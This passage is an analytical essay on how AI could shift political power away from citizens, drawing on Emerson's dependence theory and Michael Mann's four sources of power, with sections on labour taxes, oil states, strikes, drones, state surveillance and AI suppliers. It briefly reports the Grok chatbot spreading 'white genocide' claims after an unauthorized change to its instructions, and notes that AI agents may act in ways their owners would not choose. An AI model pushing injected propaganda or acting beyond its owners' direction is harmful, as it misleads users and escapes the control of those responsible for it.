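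These cases weaken the disempowerment argument less than they seem to. They show that rulers can need people badly and still give them little, whereas the argument requires that rulers who don't need people eventually give them little. Dependence can be necessary for rights without being enough to produce them. The law professor Stephen Holmes, in *The AI curse* (2026), proposes a more careful version of the argument, in which workers, women and soldiers won their rights through political movements and the need for their cooperation helped make the gains last.

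Retired people are a better counterexample. They supply no soldiers and little labour, yet governments in rich countries treat them very well. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on the loss of leverage, mentions them as a reason why the existing order might survive. Emerson's theory can explain this, because politicians want to stay in office and pensioners control many votes. But those votes only give pensioners power while politicians who lose elections leave office, and pensioners can't do much to make them leave. Soldiers, officials and workers can, but AI might replace them.

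### Who pays for the state

For now, governments depend heavily on workers. Taxes on labour, including social contributions, bring in about half of all tax revenue in the European Union, according to the European Commission. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes made up about 84% of federal revenue in 2024, although the income tax also applies to investment income.

A fall in labour's share of income would first reduce tax revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models the 27 EU countries, explains that labour is taxed more heavily than capital, so a shift of income from workers to owners widens the deficit, though automation also raises total output. If labour earns 60 of every 100 euros and is taxed at 40%, and all other income is taxed at 20%, the state collects 24 + 8 = 32 euros. If labour's share drops to 40 euros, the state collects 16 + 12 =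 28, and output has to grow by about 14% to make up the loss. Labour's share of revenue falls from 75% to 57%, so even after such a large shift in income, most of the revenue in this example still comes from workers.

Governments may also find AI profits hard to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes robots, which are located in a particular country and can be taxed there, from AI, whose value lies mostly in intellectual property that a company can hold in any country. A foreign supplier charges local firms a licence fee, the firms deduct the fee from their taxable profits, and the supplier books its profit abroad. In the simulation, the government can tax this money only through a levy on AI revenue or a tax on the licence fee.

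A ruler needs his citizens less only if he can get revenue elsewhere. A government that imports its AI might lose labour taxes and gain very little in return, which gives it a strong reason to keep people in work. The disempowerment argument therefore applies more directly to the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based.

*Position* (2026) recommends a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, partly to protect citizens from a state that no longer needs them. By the paper's own logic, this could backfire. The paper warns that governments will get their revenue from AI instead of from workers, and a token tax is one way of doing that. The tax might still be worth having, because without it the government could have no money, but it would have to come with a way for citizens to influence how the government spends the revenue.

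### Jobs, and jobs that matter

AI's effects on the labour market appear small so far and concentrated on the young. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This resembles the first stage that Drago and Laine predict, though one study of young workers can't confirm the later stages. In a study of Danish workers the same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any occupation they examined. Models have improved a lot since then, so neither result is a safe guide to the next few years.

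*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that people could all keep their jobs and still lose their leverage, so employment figures may be the wrong thing to watch. Suppose AI runs the factories, lorries and warehouses, and people move into work where customers want a human being, such as fitness classes or craft brewing. These jobs might be pleasant and well paid, but a strike by fitness instructors would not threaten the government. In Emerson's terms, the ruler has little investment in what these workers provide, however hard it is to get elsewhere.

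The same essay acknowledges a difficulty for its argument, which is that rich countries have been moving from factories to services for decades without becoming less democratic. It replies that a small number of essential workers have been enough to preserve citizens' leverage. In its example of France, services make up about 80% of the economy, but strikes in the remaining 20% can still paralyse the country, and everybody else benefits from that. The essay concedes that this is hard to falsify, since it predicts no change until the last essential workers are replaced. A more testable version would count how many power stations, ports and food distributors could run for a month without most of their staff.

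### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already need their citizens' work and taxes very little because they live off oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states, after the French word for someone who lives off investments. Their rulers can use the money to keep taxes low and pay off the people who might overthrow them. Both disempowerment arguments rely on the example of these states.

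Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, that those relying on oil exports were less democratic than comparable ones. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons don't separate the effect of oil from other differences between countries such as Norway and Saudi Arabia. They followed countries over time, some of them from 1800, and found no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, which governments took for themselves when they nationalized the industry.

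If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of the money depends on whether it reaches the ruler, which fits the evidence on AI and tax. AI profits kept by a foreign company would not free a government from depending on its taxpayers any more than Standard Oil's profits did. The finding is also mostly about whether autocracies become democratic. Norway was a long-established democracy when it found oil and still is one, which suggests that it matters whether democracy or the oil came first. Some of the countries most likely to have highly capable AI first are already democracies.

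*Position* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have long given their citizens public jobs, free health care and other benefits. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are even closer to the situation people worry AI could create, because their rulers could run the economy without much help from citizens. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and can't vote. The citizens are among the richest people in the world and have almost no say in government. Kuwaiti citizens had more say, through an elected parliament, until the emir suspended it in 2024.

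So the Gulf supports the prediction about political power much better than the prediction about neglect. Holmes expects the same of AI, with rights that rulers no longer have to respect turning into "favors, held at the pleasure of those who grant them". This describes the Gulf well, though the favours there have lasted for fifty years and are worth a good deal to the people who receive them.

Oil money can pay for guards, but guards are people who may change sides. AI may eventually do part of their work, so the comparison with oil understates the danger of AI in this respect. But anyone with a laptop can use AI, including against the government, while an oil well is of no use to an ordinary citizen.

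### Four ways to restore balance

Emerson thought that unbalanced relations are unstable, because a party with an advantage tends to use it and the other then looks for relief. Sometimes the weaker party learns to mind its position less, which Emerson called cost reduction, but this leaves the imbalance in place. There are exactly four ways to reduce the imbalance itself, because each party depends on the other and each dependence has two parts. The weaker party can want less from the stronger one or find alternatives to it, or it can get the stronger party to want more from it or have fewer alternatives.

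**Withdrawal** means wanting less of what the ruler provides. Citizens could live more simply, teach their own children and settle disputes among themselves. But they would still need protection from violence, and most would need an income. A ruler who no longer needs citizens also loses nothing when they withdraw, so withdrawal may win them some independence but no concessions.

**Alternative sources** are more promising. Citizens can use AI themselves for legal advice, teaching or organizing, especially if they can run models on their own machines. They could own shares in automated firms, which would give them an income that doesn't come through the government. Leaving the country is the traditional alternative, but AI may make it harder. Countries accept immigrants largely because they want workers, and if every government needs fewer workers at once, people who want to leave will have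 fewer places to go.

**Giving status** makes the stronger party value the relation more. Emerson pointed out that giving prestige takes little effort and that many people want it badly. A president who wants crowds to cheer him depends on the crowds, and AI cannot easily replace them if he knows the cheers aren't from people. Citizens can still give status if they lose their jobs. But it works only on a ruler who cares what they think, and it may well encourage his worst habits.

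**Coalition** among weaker parties denies the stronger party its alternatives. Emerson read Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call for such a coalition. Neuhofer and colleagues describe an experiment by Cook and Gillmore, published in 1984, in which two weak players could join forces against a strong one. They did so more often when the imbalance was greater, and coalitions split the profits almost equally with the strong player.

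Coalitions can limit AI directly. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that prevents studios from using AI to write scripts in their place. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have a ban on fully automated port equipment. Both groups of employers still needed the workers when they signed. Once AI can do the work equally well, a strike deprives the employer of nothing, so workers need to bargain over replacement before it becomes practical. But large populations often fail to organize even when they would clearly gain from it, and Mann explains why better than Emerson does.

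AI also gives some citizens something new to withhold, which is permission to build data centres. These need land, water, electricity and usually a local permit. Holmes reports a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed building one in their area, including 48% of all respondents who were strongly opposed. He regards this permission as one of the last forms of leverage people have over an economy whose assets they don't own. But the government can take land by compulsory purchase, override local planning rules or claim emergency powers over the grid. A company can also build somewhere else, so a county that refuses a data centre protects its own water, but only a coalition of many counties would put much pressure on the industry.

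### Indispensable slaves

Half a century before Emerson wrote, Weber remarked that slaves were indispensable and still powerless, which is an objection to the idea that people gain power when others depend on them.

Emerson's formula can answer part of this. The masters depended on the slaves, but power also depends on how much the slaves depended on the masters. That dependence was enormous, since a master controlled their food, their families and whether they lived. Slaves were also indispensable only as a group, because a planter could sell any one of them and buy another. They could have used their joint importance only by acting together, and laws against meeting or learning to read made that very hard.

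The American Civil War is a good test because it changed the alternatives open to enslaved people. Hundreds of thousands of them left the plantations when Union troops came near, which W. E. B. Du Bois later called a general strike. Nearly 180,000 Black men, most of them formerly enslaved, served in the Union army. The Union needed them, and the planters could not replace them. The planters had depended on their labour just as much in 1850, so the difference was that the workers now had better alternatives.

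Weber's objection still applies in another form. Emerson treats dependence in a relation as a result of what people want. A slave depends on a master because the master has guns and will use them. We can describe this as a strong wish to avoid being shot, which the master can grant, and Emerson's formula still holds. But then force explains the dependence, and the formula adds little. We can't use it to work out when a ruler will find it easier to threaten people than to bargain with them.

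That is a serious gap where AI is concerned. Watching and punishing a large population used to take many people. If AI greatly reduces the number needed, a ruler could still need his citizens' work but give them less for it, as slave owners did. Many proposals aim to keep people economically necessary, but that would then protect them much less than the disempowerment arguments suggest.

Emerson has something like a theory of rights. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the other professors support the rule. If the dean orders the professor to polish the dean's car, they take the professor's side. Emerson thought that all legitimate authority works like this, as power that a coalition both supports and limits. He is realistic about what sustains a right, but he leaves out courts and constitutions, which can keep working for a while after the coalition becomes inactive.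 That extra time could be valuable if AI changes the balance of power faster than people can organize.

Emerson's theory is least useful for understanding what rulers care about. A newborn baby has no work or votes to withhold, yet most parents will do almost anything for it. In Emerson's terms, the parents are heavily invested in the child, but if we infer that investment from their kindness, it doesn't explain the kindness. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets what each partner is worth, so the results can prove the theory wrong. To test it on a real ruler, we would need to know what he wanted before we saw how he behaved. The less a ruler needs from his citizens, the more their treatment depends on what he cares about.

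## The ideological, economic, military and political sources

Emerson's formula describes a priest, a banker and a general in the same way, as people who control something others want. Mann was more interested in how they differ. A church, a bank and an army organize different people over different distances, and AI can replace some of those people much more easily than others.

### Networks instead of societies

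In a 2012 preface to the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), Mann argues that "there is no such thing as a single, whole society". He rejects the usual picture of a society as a container, in which France holds one economy, government, army and culture that all stop at its border. Each source of power produces its own networks, and these have rarely had the same boundaries. A French peasant in 1200 might sell grain in the nearest town, owe labour to a lord who fought for the king of England, and take his religion from a priest whose superiors answered to Rome.

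In Adereth's *An interview with Michael Mann*, Mann admits that the claim was provocative. Nation states do have borders that matter, and their inhabitants have more in common than the subjects of most earlier states did.

The idea of society as overlapping networks suits AI better than the idea of society as a single bounded unit. A tax office in Lisbon can use a model that a Californian company trained on Taiwanese chips and runs in an Irish data centre. This may strengthen the Portuguese government's control over taxpayers while weakening its control over its own records, so asking how it affects Portuguese society as a whole is too vague.

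### Reach and logistics

Each of Mann's four sources meets a need. The University of Sussex's teaching notes, *Sources of power*, list these needs as meaning, subsistence, defence and central regulation. But Mann doesn't think the strength of a need explains how much power comes from meeting it. People want affection at least as badly as they want regulation, yet families, which supply most of the affection, rarely control anybody outside the household because they can't organize a million people the way a tax office can.

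Mann therefore studies the logistics of power, meaning how far an organization can send its people, goods and orders, and how well it can control them when they arrive. One of his examples, which Domhoff repeats, is that until recently an army could carry only enough food to march 50 or 60 miles, or about four days at 15 miles a day. A king who wanted to fight further away had to live off the countryside or rely on local lords to feed his men, which gave the lords some power over him. Technology matters in this theory because it changes how many people an organization can reach and how many it needs to do so. AI mostly changes the logistics of reading, writing and checking, whereas railways changed the logistics of moving things.

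Mann describes the reach of organizations with two pairs of terms. **Extensive** power organizes many people over a large territory. The Persian empire stretched from Egypt to the Indus, but most of its subjects owed it little beyond tribute. **Intensive** power gets a high level of commitment from the people it covers, as Sparta did by raising boys in barracks from the age of seven. **Authoritative** power works through commands that people knowingly obey, as in a Roman legion. **Diffused** power spreads without anybody commanding it. After the Black Death killed a third or more of England's people, Parliament ordered labourers to work for their old wages, but wages rose over the following decades because workers were scarce.

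Mann gives an example of each combination of the two pairs: an army's command structure (intensive and authoritative), a militaristic empire (extensive and authoritative), a general strike (intensive and diffused) and market exchange (extensive and diffused).

An AI company has an unusual mixture of these kinds of power. It has authoritative control over its own systems in every country where they run. Its influence on users is mostly diffused, because nobody orders them to take a chatbot's advice. Intensive power is harder to get from AI, because it depends on persuading people to make sacrifices, as monasteries and regiments persuade their members to give up sleep, money and sometimes their lives. Software can't make those sacrifices for people, but it sometimes makes them unnecessary. A camera, for example, can watch a gate all night in place of a guard who would have to be persuaded to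 stay awake.

### Ideological power

In the third volume of his series, Mann traces ideological power to the need to find meaning in life, share norms and take part in rituals with other people. A transcendent ideology, such as a new religion, breaks through existing institutions and draws followers from all of them. An immanent ideology, such as a regiment's pride in itself, strengthens a group that already exists. An institutionalized ideology is one that people take for granted, and Mann's example is patriarchy.

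Ideas need an organization to spread them. According to Schroeder, in *An Anatomy of Power*, Mann doubts that the message of the French Revolution spread very far, because the revolutionaries' networks could not carry it far beyond France and Napoleon's defeat in 1815 limited its reach.

People asked to spread an ideology can refuse. In 1942 Vidkun Quisling's government in occupied Norway ordered teachers to join a new Nazi-style union and planned to train children in its ideology. Most of the country's 12,000 or so teachers refused in writing. The government arrested about 1,000 of them and sent roughly half of those to forced labour in the Arctic, but it could not run the schools without teachers and gave up.

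AI tutors would probably have taught the new curriculum the next morning. A small incident has already shown how little cooperation such a change needs. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was clumsy, and xAI reversed it, but a subtler change might have lasted longer.

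AI can replace some carriers of meaning more easily than others:

- **The press** is the most exposed, because its product is text and readers rarely meet the person who wrote it. In March 2025 the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio* began publishing a daily four-page edition written by AI, with its journalists asking the questions. AI is much worse at persuading a frightened official to talk, and without reporters it would have little new to write about. It can also replace newspapers from the reader's side. In a 2025 survey by the Reuters Institute across 48 markets, 7% of people used chatbots for news every week, and 15% of those under 25 did.
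- **Schools** are less exposed. An AI tutor can explain fractions at any hour, but parents also rely on schools to look after their children, and many children work only when an adult is watching.
- **Churches** may be the least exposed. In 2023 more than 300 people in the German town of Fürth attended a Protestant service that ChatGPT had largely written and avatars on a screen delivered. It drew a crowd, but as a novelty. Mann's definition of ideological power includes ritual with other people, and an institution such as the Catholic Church decides for itself who may perform its rituals. It can simply rule that software doesn't count.

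AI mostly amplifies ideological power, by letting a small movement answer every enquirer personally and in any language. Persuasion experiments can test how much this changes minds. AI can't substitute for believers, because a religion followed only by chatbots has no power over anyone. But it can fake them, which may be enough to convince an isolated doubter that everyone else agrees.

### Economic power

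In Mann's account, economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature produces. It has all four kinds of reach. Production mobilizes labour intensively under a manager's authority, while trade connects people over large distances and markets constrain them without anyone giving orders. Economic power rarely changes societies suddenly, but it affects most people's daily lives more than the other sources do, because they work for about a third of the day.

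Software is the best-documented case of AI doing production work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The following April, he put the share at well over 30%. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

Both firms sell AI coding tools, and nobody outside them has audited these figures. Self-reports can be wrong even without a commercial motive. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

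Even an accurate figure for the share of code that AI writes wouldn't tell us how many engineers a company could lose. Pichai added that engineers review and accept what AI generates. Suppose engineers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI takes over 80% of that, saving 24% of their time (0.3 × 0.8). The company could do the same work with about a quarter fewer engineers, but a strike by the rest would still stop the work. Even if AI wrote all the code, the company would still need most of its engineers as long as they had other work that AI can't do.

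Automation of physical work is further behind, though it began long before language models. The mining company Rio Tinto controls driverless lorries in Australian iron-ore mines from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. These mines are on private land with few pedestrians. On public roads, the American company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the lorry's manufacturer asked for one. Factories had an average of 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Even South Korea, which had the most, had 1,012, or about one for every ten employees.

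AI can replace some of the people who produce things, but it can't replace customers in the same way. A company can sell to other companies instead of households, but someone at the end of the chain of sales has to want the final product.

### Military power

Mann told Adereth that his involvement in the campaign for nuclear disarmament persuaded him to add military power as a separate source. Many of his friends on the left thought the arms race was a product of the struggle between capitalism and communism, but he thought it resembled earlier contests between great powers.

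Mann first defined military power as the organization of physical force in the form of concentrated coercion. He later decided that "coercion" was too weak, because an employer who threatens to sack a worker is also using coercion. His revised definition is "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence", which includes criminal gangs and terrorists as well as armies.

Mann argues that strict hierarchy and comradeship together make soldiers obey and keep them from running away. According to Schroeder's summary in *Global Powers*, Siniša Malešević objects in a chapter that Mann neglects the solidarity of small units, which keeps soldiers fighting when they no longer care about the cause. Machines don't depend on comradeship, so a commander with enough of them could stop worrying about morale. Replacing soldiers with machines would also remove the people who might refuse to fire on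 a crowd.

The war in Ukraine shows how much human labour such weapons still need. Most attack drones there have had a human pilot who watches a video feed. Jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, so engineers have added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and finishes the attack by itself. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army needs on average nearly seven drones for each hit at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%, so the same pilots can hit about five times as many targets.

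AI that lets each pilot hit more targets amplifies an army's power in a war with a long front, because commanders always have more targets and will keep every pilot. But a government putting down a protest in one city has a limited number of targets, so it could manage with the most loyal fifth of its pilots.

Weapons that choose their own targets exist, but the evidence about their use is patchy. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that they had killed anyone that way. American policy doesn't ban such weapons but requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase open to broad interpretation.

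Weapons also need people to build, move, charge and repair them. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took at least 168 people. Cheap drones need far fewer. But when Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones in June 2025, President Zelensky said that each had its own pilot, and the preparations had taken more than 18 months. Ukrainian units have assaulted positions with ground robots, and one unit reported in the winter of 2025 that an armed robot had held a position for about six weeks, though its crew had to keep reloading and servicing it.

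Being able to kill people also doesn't mean being able to rule them. Mann told Adereth that the United States has won no significant war since 1945. He overlooked Kuwait in 1991, but the claim fits Vietnam and Afghanistan. He argued that the United States fails to win because Americans won't accept large numbers of their own dead, and because an occupier can no longer find enough local people willing to help it rule. Autonomous weapons could remove much of the first obstacle but not the second, unless AI can also do the work of the missing local officials.

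### Political power

Mann defines political power as the centralized regulation of social life within a territory. Only states have political power in this sense, so the definition is narrower than Weber's usage and excludes a company's internal politics.

Mann also distinguishes despotic power, which a state exercises over society without consulting it, from infrastructural power, which is its ability to carry out decisions within society. Medieval kings had little of either. According to Mann, the functions of the English state in 1505 involved less than one per cent of national wealth. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had a great deal of both kinds of power, while modern democracies have little despotic power but plenty of infrastructural power.

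A state that regulates a territory has to know what is in it. It used to need surveyors, customs officers and inspectors to find out, and AI can already do some of this work. In 2022 the French tax authority announced that software had found about 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs of nine départements, worth about €10 million in tax. Officials still checked the results. Since 2023 EU countries have also had to monitor subsidized farmland with satellite images. Previously, inspectors visited about one farm in 20. Both systems can run on image recognition much older than today's language models.

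Enforcement is harder to automate than monitoring. People still have to serve notices, tow cars and guard borders, so AI amplifies this part of the state more than it replaces it. Weber's theory is better suited to the separate question of replacing the officials who decide cases.

Infrastructural power runs in both directions. As Schroeder explains in *An Anatomy of Power*, the organizations that let the state reach into society also let groups in society influence the state. A farmer can argue with an inspector, who may warn the ministry that its rule makes no sense, but she can't do that if a satellite monitors her farm instead. If AI replaces these points of contact, a state may gain infrastructural power and become more despotic at the same time.

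AI also makes Mann's definition harder to apply, because the centre may be outside the territory. Since the late 2010s, Estonia has kept copies of critical government databases in Luxembourg so that the state could keep working through an invasion, under an agreement that gives the site protections like those of an embassy. This arrangement protects Estonia's independence, but a state whose daily administration runs on a foreign company's computers has a centre abroad without the same protections.

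### One technology in all four networks

Friedrich Engels thought economic power was ultimately decisive. Mann asked whether any of the four sources is ultimately decisive, and in 2012 answered "probably the Weberian 'no'". Part of his reasoning is that each source develops mainly out of its own past. Luther, for example, worked out his theology in response to disputes within the Catholic Church, and armies usually reorganize in response to other armies. When one source does affect another, it often does so through a peripheral feature. The iron industry helped decide wars because it could make cannons, before it was very important to the economy as a whole.

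Drones fit this pattern well. Ukraine's attack drones grew out of hobbyists' racing and camera drones, which hardly anyone would have considered a military asset ten years earlier. The attack drones depend heavily on cheap parts from China.

Mann's answer can hold even when a single technology feeds all four sources. Steam strengthened all of them without making any permanently supreme. It powered cotton mills, printed *The Times* from 1814 and carried Prussian troops to war with Austria in 1866, and railways let officials in the capital reach distant provinces easily.

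A few companies train the most capable AI models, and factories, newspapers, armies and ministries can all rent the same ones. A mill's steam engine could break down without stopping a newspaper's printing press, but organisations that share a supplier can fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights, taking Sky News off the air in Britain and disrupting emergency call centres in several American states.

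This could give the economic source, which includes the suppliers, unusual influence over the other three. But states also have influence over the suppliers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and chip companies that wanted the sales have had to obey.

Mann's position would survive a period in which economic power dominated, because he denies only that one source is *ultimately* primary. In the second volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, he argues that economic and military power together did most to shape the West in the eighteenth century. Because he allows for such periods, his claim is hard to refute, and he describes his approach as more a model than a hard theory. AI would count against it if ideological, military and political power stopped developing out of their own pasts. We might then see armies, churches and governments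 reorganize for decades mainly because suppliers had released new AI models.

### Whether armies and states are separate

Most theorists treat military power as part of the state. Mann separates them for mostly historical reasons. The first states had little military capability, many later ones did not control all the armed forces on their territory, and soldiers have often conquered land or overthrown governments on their own initiative. Yet the two have been closely linked. Mann (2013) writes in *The rise of the modern state* that military activities dominated what states did in 1760 and still absorbed half of their resources in 1910.

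The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi objected that states, not just armies, rule through fear, because physical force lies behind every law. Mann replied that most states rarely use lethal force on their own citizens, and usually escalate in stages when they do. They send police with batons first, then mixed units that fire into the air, and finally soldiers who shoot to kill. He accepts that the Nazi and Stalinist states skipped these stages, but thinks that such fusions of political and military power don't make the distinction between them useless.

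This escalation usually brings in new people, who may refuse. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the East German authorities had police, soldiers and factory militias ready for a march of about 70,000 people. Some militiamen had refused to turn up, and nobody gave the order to shoot. If a government could move from warning a crowd to killing people in it by changing a setting on the same machines, it could escalate without delay and without new people who might refuse. Mann's distinction between political and military power would then describe that state badly, since one small staff would both regulate and kill.

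Drones also help armed groups that have no state, which strengthens Mann's case. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 had built their own attack drones. Software that lets a weapon find its target without a skilled pilot should help such groups at least as much as armies, since the groups have fewer trained people. So AI may combine military and political power in strong states while separating them further in weak ones.

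### Artefactual power

Some sociologists think four sources are too few. Heiskala (2016), in *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions*, proposes six: natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, military and political. "Cultural" replaces "ideological", natural power brings in the environment, and artefactual power concerns the things people make. Heiskala also wants Mann to engage with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, whose example of the speed bump illustrates artefactual power. Drivers slow down to protect their suspension, whether or not they respect the law, so the bump controls their speed as a police officer would.

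Schroeder similarly complains that Mann does not treat science and technology as a separate source of power. Mann replied in his third volume that science greatly increases what people can do together, but gives scientists very little power over others, because they put their discoveries at the service of people who already have power. His example is nuclear energy, which physicists made possible but governments and companies control.

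The case for artefactual power is stronger with AI than with speed bumps. A speed bump does one job that somebody planned in detail, whereas an AI agent can do work that its owner never thought about, and may do it in a way he wouldn't have chosen. A theory made up entirely of networks of people leaves this out. But treating AI as a separate source could hide the power of the people who own it. When a city installs speed bumps, it is the council that gains control over drivers. Similarly, as long as somebody can reliably direct an AI system, Mann's four sources already cover it as a change in logistics, and a fifth adds little. Artefactual power becomes a useful concept when the people who own a system can't direct it or can't do without it. For example, a bank that can no longer process payments without its AI has to adapt to the system's faults, even though it owns the system.

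Mann kept to four sources in his later book *On Wars* (2023).

### Why people hand over decisions

Mann built his model from history and made little use of human motives. In *Power and Leadership*, the physicist Bar-Yam (2018) tries to derive the same four sources from those motives. He defines power as the transfer of decisions about one person's actions to somebody else, and gives four reasons why a person might agree to this. The person may expect to gain from having a leader at all (political power), or the leader may threaten them (military), reward them (economic) or change what they value (ideological).

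Suppose a headman wants a villager to dig part of an irrigation ditch. In this example, with invented numbers, the villager loses 5 in effort by digging and, if he digs alone, gains 2 in extra crops.

| Kind of power | What the headman does | Digging is worth | Refusing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2 − 5 = −3 | 0 |
| Political | Gets the whole village digging, so that the ditch brings the villager 9 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 0 |
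| Military | Threatens a beating that the villager rates at −6 | −3 | −6 |
| Economic | Pays a wage worth 4 | −3 + 4 = 1 | 0 |
| Ideological | Convinces him that digging is a sacred duty, which he values at 4 | −3 + 4 = 1 | 0 |

The villager digs in every case but the first. The political row rests on the assumption that the headman can keep him from using the water if he refuses to dig, which real headmen have trouble doing.

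A headman with a robot digger can get the ditch dug without any of these methods. On Bar-Yam's definition, he has no power over the villager in digging, because the villager has not transferred any decision to him. The definition covers people whom AI makes more productive but not those it replaces. It would apply to them again only if the headman wanted something else from them, such as permission to cross their fields.

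Bar-Yam's distinction between rewards and threats is more helpful. He points out that a wage works much like a threat if the alternative is starvation. In Emerson's terms, growing dependence can turn an offer into coercion even if the offer stays the same.

Bar-Yam also claims that the four kinds of power have gradually separated over history. Caesar held all of them, while an idealized modern democracy divides them among different groups. He suggests that separation may help a society compete, but accepts that many countries fall short of it, including the United States, where he thinks the rich have too much influence on politics. European history doesn't show a steady trend toward separation. In Domhoff's account of Mann's work, medieval Europe had weak kings, an independent Church, lords with their own knights and merchants with unusual autonomy. From about the fourteenth century, states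 and capitalists grew strong together and brought the churches and armies under their control.

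## Total power, its distribution, and whether inequalities pile up

The rising states and capitalists of Europe gained some of their power at the expense of churches and lords, and some by becoming able to do things that nobody had been able to do before, such as sending ships to India and back. AI could likewise give some people power at others' expense, add to what everybody can do, or both.

### Whether everyone can gain power at once

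Many theorists have thought that total power cannot grow. The political scientist Robert Gilpin held that one state's gain in power is always another's loss, even if both are getting richer. Game theorists call this zero-sum, because the gains and losses cancel out. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) finds the same assumption in Thucydides and among the mercantilists, who also applied it to wealth.

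In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills argued that a small and irresponsible class increasingly ran the United States. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons complained in a 1957 review that Mills had looked only at how people divide power, when power, like wealth, has to be produced before it can be divided.

In 1963, Parsons defined power as a general capacity to get members of a society to carry out binding obligations. These obligations are legitimate because they serve collective goals, and the authorities can punish people who ignore them. A robber with a gun has power in Weber's sense but not in Parsons's, because the victim has no legitimate obligation to hand over a wallet.

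Parsons compared government with banking to explain how a society creates power. Suppose savers deposit 100 in a bank and the bank lends out 90. The savers can still spend their 100 and the borrowers can spend 90, as long as the savers don't all want their money at once. Similarly, citizens who trust a government accept obligations without knowing exactly what it will do with them, which lets it attempt things it couldn't before. Parsons's example was the New Deal. When trust collapses, power shrinks, as credit does in a bank run, and his example was McCarthyism. If trust doesn't change, the total amount of power stays the same, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

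Parsons assumed that new power has to come from people's commitments. A government with AI officials might be able to do much more without asking anybody to commit to anything. Its added power would not depend on commitments that people could withdraw, just as a bank that lends only its own money has no depositors who could start a run.

This dispute led to the distinction between collective power, which people gain over nature or outsiders by cooperating, and distributive power, which some people hold over others. Mann adopted the distinction and argued that most social relations contain both kinds at once. People who cooperate on anything large need supervisors, and supervisors are well placed to keep more than their share.

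According to Read, Mann describes the first states, around 3000 BC, as having created great collective power but probably left most of their inhabitants worse off. People had become tied to particular land and neighbours, and could no longer escape their rulers. In *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power* (2012), Domhoff argues that collective power emerged long before distributive power. Before states existed, members of a small group may have been able to ridicule, shun or even kill anyone who tried to dominate them.

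### Objections to Parsons

Lukes objected to Parsons's definition itself, and to Hannah Arendt's, which identified power with people acting together. He accepted that one could define power in these ways, but thought such definitions were out of line with what people have usually meant by the word and hid the conflict that makes power worth studying. In *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), Anthony Giddens made the related complaint that Parsons was at least as partisan as the theorists he criticized, because he mostly treated the main questions about coercion as unimportant.

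Read is more sympathetic to Parsons, but his objection is more serious. Parsons explains how a society's total power grows, but not how much of it anyone in particular gets. Read compares him to an economist who can track a country's GDP but not the income of a typical household. The theory also gives no way to distinguish goals that people share from a privileged group's goals that everyone has to serve, so it fits an oligarchy as well as a democracy.

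None of this shows that total power is fixed. Parsons could be right that it grows, and Mills could still be right that a few people were getting most of it.

### Richer and weaker at the same time

Suppose AI triples a country's output from 100 to 300, while the share going to people who live on wages falls from 60% to 25%.

| | Total output | Wage earners | Everyone else | Wage earners' income per 1 of everyone else's |
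|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1.50 |
| With AI | 300 | 75 | 225 | 0.33 |

Wage earners are 25% richer than before, but they have gone from having 1.5 times as much as everyone else to having a third as much.

Their own income matters more when they want things whose price doesn't depend on what other people spend, such as most medicines. It also affects how long they can hold out in a dispute. If they need 50 a year to live on, they can now save 25 a year instead of 10, so a year's savings would support a strike two and a half times as long. This gives them more power, provided that employers still need them.

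Wage earners' share of income matters more when two sides compete for something in limited supply. If both sides spend a tenth of their income on political advertising, the wage earners' part of the airtime falls from 60% (6 out of 10) to 25% (7.5 out of 30), although they are spending more than before. Competition for land and the best lawyers works in much the same way, as does military competition, which is why Gilpin cared about relative gains.

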